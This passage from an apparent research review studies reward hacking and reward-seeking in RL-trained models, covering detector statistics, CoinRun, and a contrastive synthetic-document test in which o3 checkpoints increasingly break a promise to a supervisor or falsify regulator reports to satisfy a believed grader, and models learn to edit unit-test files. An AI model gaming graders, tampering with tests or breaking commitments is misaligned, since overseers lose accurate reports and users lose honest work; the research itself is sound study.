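$$\Delta=\text{average of }\bigl[\ell(\text{response}\mid\text{question})-\ell(\text{response}\mid\text{question, rubric})\bigr].$$

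This measure approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. In all four runs, its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score. A developer could have used it to decide when to stop the weak-verifier runs, since the training reward gave no indication of when to do so.

A reference reward can share the proxy's flaws. The panel used the same rubrics as the proxy, which rewarded complete answers but left out other qualities. Even when the model was trained with a stronger verifier, judges using the rubrics preferred it to the original, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's responses had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The proxy and reference scores may therefore rise together because both omit the same qualities. If the scores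 diverge, that still doesn't show which feature of a response the policy has learned to produce.

### Changing what should not matter

An evaluator stress test looks for such a feature directly by editing a response in a way that shouldn't affect its quality, such as adding headings or a confident opening, and checking whether the score changes. The tests in *From Accuracy to Robustness* did this by adding meaningless text to answers.

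A change in score shows that a policy *could* exploit the feature. To find out whether a particular policy does, a developer can remove the feature from its responses and score them again. Suppose training raises the average score from 0.40 to 0.70. If the developer then removes decorative headings from both sets of responses and the scores are 0.40 and 0.45, then 0.25 of the 0.30 gain depended on the headings. This conclusion holds only if removing the headings leaves the responses' true quality unchanged. Removing a heading such as "Seek urgent help if" would lower the quality, because it contains information the reader needs.

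Someone also has to decide what true quality means, which is difficult even for simple tasks. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), three reinforcement learning researchers and two industry practitioners independently proposed true objectives for 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. They then revised their proposals over three rounds until at least 80% agreed. The objectives included finishing a game, using energy efficiently and, for online services, sales instead of clicks.

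Experts can agree on an objective that differs from the one the designer had in mind. For example, the usual reward for a simulated running robot mostly encourages speed and only slightly penalizes effort. A policy that runs fast but wastes energy scores poorly on the experts' objective, yet it does what the reward's designer asked for. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition chosen beforehand.

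Shihab and colleagues then combined six automatic detectors and tested them on 2,156 episodes that three experts had labelled. Of the episodes flagged as reward hacking, 78.4% contained it (precision), and the detectors found 81.7% of all reward-hacking episodes (recall). They chose the thresholds by cross-validation on the same episodes, so accuracy may be lower on new environments.

Precision also depends on how common reward hacking is. If it occurred in 20% of the labelled episodes, the reported figures would imply that the detectors flag 5.6% of normal episodes. If only 2% of a developer's episodes involved hacking, the same detectors would produce about 55 false alarms for every 16 correct detections, and precision would fall to 23%.

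Some of the detectors need the true reward. One compares the ratio of proxy reward to true reward with its normal value, and another checks for a falling correlation between the two. A developer who can calculate the true reward for every episode can see that a policy is failing without these detectors. Another detector flags unusual sequences of actions, so it may also flag a good new strategy. For the 13,091 episodes without expert labels, Shihab and colleagues used agreement among at least three detectors as the label, which they acknowledge is circular.

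### Moving the coin

A more direct test puts the policy in an environment where the proxy and the goal require different behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from 2022, in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the platform game CoinRun. The agent received a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles, so the failure didn't come from a general loss of skill.

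The objective was still to collect the coin, and the reward formula was correct throughout, but going to the coin's usual location no longer helped. A policy can therefore learn to follow a proxy even when the reward is correctly specified, if the training environments never separate the proxy from the goal.

This kind of test requires guessing what the policy might be following. Moving the coin would not show whether the policy relies on the coin's colour. The new environment must also change little else, or the policy may fail only because the situation is unfamiliar.

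Another problem is that language models may recognize the test. In one test by Højmark and colleagues, the user asks for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt shows that the grader rewards even ones. In one response, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and ignored the user. Another response, to a similar test, favoured users in the expectation that graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that the intended behaviour can come from beliefs about the grader.

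Højmark and colleagues compare what the same model does under different beliefs, because its written reasoning isn't enough to show what drives its actions. They point out that a model can act on beliefs it never writes down, and that its reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to its final action.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, developed this test with OpenAI. Researchers first train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that present certain claims as true. This method, called synthetic document finetuning, was developed earlier to change a model's beliefs. The documents describe what people or graders want but never show a model acting on it, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour.

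For example, one copy learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. Both then solve the same programming problems, which don't mention either preference. If $P_1$ is the share of solutions with comprehensions from the first copy and $P_2$ the share from the second, the behavioural gap is

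$$P_1-P_2\quad\text{or, in log-odds,}\quad \ln\frac{P_1}{1-P_1}-\ln\frac{P_2}{1-P_2}.$$

A positive gap means that the model favors what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues mainly use log-odds because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move. They also tested two other style choices: whether code uses single or double quotation marks, and whether it handles errors or stops when it meets one. None of these choices affects whether a solution is correct.

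Højmark and colleagues first tried changing only the models' belief about the grader, which would have followed the causal definition more closely, but the models also changed their beliefs about what everyone else wanted. One model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that an invented EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must want to comply, so it used comprehensions. Giving the other party the opposite preference rules out this explanation.

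This makes the gap harder to interpret, because it now depends on two influences. As a simplification, suppose the grader's preference shifts the log-odds by $g$ and the user's by $u$, from a starting level $b$. The two copies then have log-odds of $b+g-u$ and $b-g+u$, so the gap is $2(g-u)$. A model that follows both equally has a gap of zero, even if it is very sensitive to the grader. A positive gap shows that the grader has more influence than the user, and a rising gap could mean that the grader's influence grew or that the user's shrank.

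The experiments included four authorities: the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law was a control, since it should matter little in programming. Each copy of a model trained on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens, split equally between two of these authorities.

### Checking the test on models with known aims

To check whether the test correctly identifies the authority a model tries to please, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In new situations where the three authorities' preferences differed, each version sided with its own authority 67–72% of the time.

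On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified which authority each of the three versions was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points against users. Across four sets of tasks, the test was also right for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three sets.

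The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. Training had moved the third version towards users on every set, so the measured *changes* were in the right direction. Højmark and colleagues attribute the remaining error to weak training of that version, but the test could instead be biased towards the grader. The validation gives stronger support for comparing versions of a model than for treating zero as the exact neutral point between the grader and users.

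They then tested models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks with exploitable unit tests. These models had learned to cheat by changing the test files. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. The figures are for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over comparisons with the three other authorities. In Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

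Højmark and colleagues' documents contained nothing about changing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than one trick. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat faster than Kimi and reasoned about reward more openly, which is consistent with the difference in the measurements.

### Breaking a promise

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a training run of o3 that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities, every style choice and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew against all three other authorities. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little.

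They also tested a more consequential choice than the one about quotation marks. In one task, the model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, but it can get them only by promising a supervisor not to use that tool. It then has to break the promise or leave the task unfinished. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set stated that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task completed.

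| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.21 |

The late checkpoint's 9% isn't reassuring, because the model was again doing what it believed the grader wanted. The documents in that condition said that the leadership wanted the task done. Anyone who saw only this result would have concluded that the model was honest.

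In one case from the 87%, the model recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered how the grader would judge the result, concluded that the unit tests would fail if it kept its promise, and broke the promise. This example is also hand-picked. In a second task, where a model could falsify a report to regulators, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

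Most of the late checkpoint's gap came from a fall in dishonesty. Before seeing any documents, this checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Documents describing a grader that rewards completion left the rate almost unchanged, while documents describing one that rewards honesty cut it to 9%. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises less common. Højmark and colleagues suspect that exposure to so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general.

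### Side effects of the documents

The comparison between the two copies cancels side effects that they share, such as a general increase in honesty, but not effects that occur in only one copy. Training on the documents also weakened the aims of the three test versions of gpt-oss-120b. They sided with their own authority about 70% of the time before this training and 37–46% of the time afterwards, although the documents concerned different choices. They still favoured that authority by a wide margin, but the finetuning clearly changed more in the models than a single belief.

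Some authorities may also be more plausible than others. It is easier to believe that a grader checks for double quotation marks than that OpenAI's executives do. Training could widen this difference and make the grader seem more influential in later checkpoints. When Højmark and colleagues asked the models to rate the documents' realism, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for all authorities, by similar amounts. They call this weak evidence because a model's rating of a document may not match how firmly it absorbs the content.

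Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning. Among the longest responses on ten sets of tasks built around ethical conflicts, about 1% mentioned the claims at the early checkpoint and 11% at the late one. A greater tendency to recall any belief could therefore look like a greater interest in the grader. Two findings count against this explanation: the gaps between the other authorities grew much less, and the grader's gap still increased when the analysis included only responses that recalled the documents correctly.

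The second finding is less convincing than the first because the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of the ten sets, and none on several. The few that remain may be unusual, since a checkpoint that rarely reasons about its grader may do so mainly in situations where the grader matters.

Højmark and colleagues report a posterior probability of 1.000 that the grader's average gap over all 14 sets of tasks grew. This figure accounts for the limited number of responses but not for chance in training the copies, since each result comes from a single copy. They repeated one setting five times with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model, and the results differed by up to six percentage points. The repetitions used an older version of the method and shared more than 80% of their documents, so independent repetitions might differ more. A difference of six points would hardly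 affect the late checkpoint's gap of 78 points, but it is more than a third of the early checkpoint's gap of 16.

### Recognizing the test, and other contexts

Teaching a belief through documents avoids putting an obvious conflict in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues searched the models' reasoning for signs that they doubted the new beliefs and found no clear cases. But more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

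The results also depend on the tasks. The grader's gap clearly grew on short Python problems and the promise task. On programming tasks combined with a moral dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.171. On longer tool-use exercises, the three comparisons with the grader gave probabilities between 0.598 and 0.806.

A small gap may mean that a model's behavior doesn't depend on the grader or that the model failed to recall what it had learned. In the promise task, for example, Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote error-handling code, whichever authority wanted it, and mentioned the relevant documents in only about 1% of its responses. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably, so they warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

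This warning applies to the first independent replication attempt. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. The effect did not replicate. Olmo's training may not have made it more reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked as well on this model. Either way, the increase in o3 comes from one training run of one model, so it is too early to treat it as a general result of reinforcement learning.

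### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

One reason to expect the increase elsewhere is that satisfying the grader is useful in almost every training environment. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue for the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, enough diversity can make up for a low initial probability of reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common.

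A basic relation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, helps explain how traits spread. Let $s$ be 1 if a response has a certain trait and 0 otherwise, and let $T$ be the share of responses with the trait. If an update changes each response's probability in proportion to its score $A$, and the scores average zero, then

$$\Delta T=\varepsilon\,\text{Cov}(s,A)=\varepsilon\,T\,\bar A_s,$$

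where ε is the size of the update and $\bar A_s$ is the average score of responses with the trait. A trait becomes more common if its responses score above average, whether or not the trait is the reason.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with a small artificial policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the researchers varied how strongly a separate trait correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. More talk about graders during training is therefore weak evidence that this reasoning earns the reward, since it could accompany something else that does.

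Similar equations can produce useful forecasts for language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions based on how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how well it scores. After fitting one constant to a single run, the developers predicted the gains in individual parts of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. They also predicted whether a misbehaviour would spread or decline under different rewards, using only measurements from before training.

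To see why variety might matter, suppose a model can solve each environment either by using a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards. At first, the model is 10,000 times as likely to use the trick. Both strategies earn the same reward, and reinforcing a strategy throughout training multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With $N$ environments, each trick is reinforced in only $1/N$ of training, while reasoning about the grader is reinforced in all of it. The odds of reasoning about the grader relative to using the trick therefore grow by a factor of $e^{10(1-1/N)}$.

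| Environments | Growth in relative odds | Final odds of grader reasoning against the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 5 | 2,981 | 0.3 to 1 |
| 20 | 13,360 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 19,930 | 2.0 to 1 |

This calculation assumes that learning to reason about the grader in one environment transfers fully to the others, and that no trick transfers. If the reasoning had to be relearned in each environment, a variety of environments would give it no advantage.

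Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, so varied training environments would benefit it as much as reward-seeking. Variety alone therefore doesn't explain why a model would learn to satisfy the grader instead of the user. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader's judgement differs from what the user wants, or where reward-seeking is easier to learn. Adding environments with accurate graders might make a model less dependent on tricks without making it less honest.

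Apollo Research reports testing the decomposition on several training pipelines and models. A good account of how traits change doesn't establish the hypothesis about variety, which depends on how well each strategy transfers. Researchers could test that hypothesis directly by training the same model on different numbers of environments with equal computation, then measuring the grader's gap in each version. The o3 experiment can't provide this comparison because it followed only one run.

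### An equivalent test for simulator data

No comparable contrastive test appears to exist for policies trained on simulator data. The belief test can't be used on a robot arm's policy, which takes in joint angles and positions and has no beliefs about a grader. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking deliberately excludes such policies. They give the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that had no concept of reward but exploited it by circling and hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race.

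The closest existing experiments changed the proxy reward and kept the true reward fixed. For example, Liu, Neary and colleagues negated the simulator's reward, and Gupta, Chandak and colleagues added misleading hints. They measured the policies' performance on the true task, but this measure can miss the proxy's influence if several behaviours perform equally well.

Two training runs with opposite proxy rewards would reveal the proxy's influence on the policy. Suppose the robot arm can approach the cube equally well from the left or the right. The simulator adds a small bonus for approaching from the left in one run and from the right in the other, while the true reward on the real arm stays the same. The test would compare how often each policy approaches from the left on the real arm.

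Pooled training should produce a clear difference, because it trains the policy partly to collect the bonus. The REINFORCE version of multi-fidelity policy gradients should produce almost no difference on average, because the proxy doesn't affect its expected update if the coefficient is fixed in advance. A consistent difference in the PPO version could come from the bias that resetting the simulated runs can add. Each proxy would need several training runs, because a policy may settle on one side by chance.

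This comparison tests the training method. To test a finished policy, a developer would have to separate the proxy from the goal in the environment, as in CoinRun. For example, if the simulator wrongly gave the holding bonus whenever the gripper was closed, the developer could test the robot with a cube that is slightly too wide to grasp but easy to push to the goal. A policy that closes the gripper beside the cube and waits has probably learned to collect the bonus. A policy that tries to grip the cube and fails may only lack practice with wide cubes, so the test should also include cubes of the usual size in unfamiliar positions.
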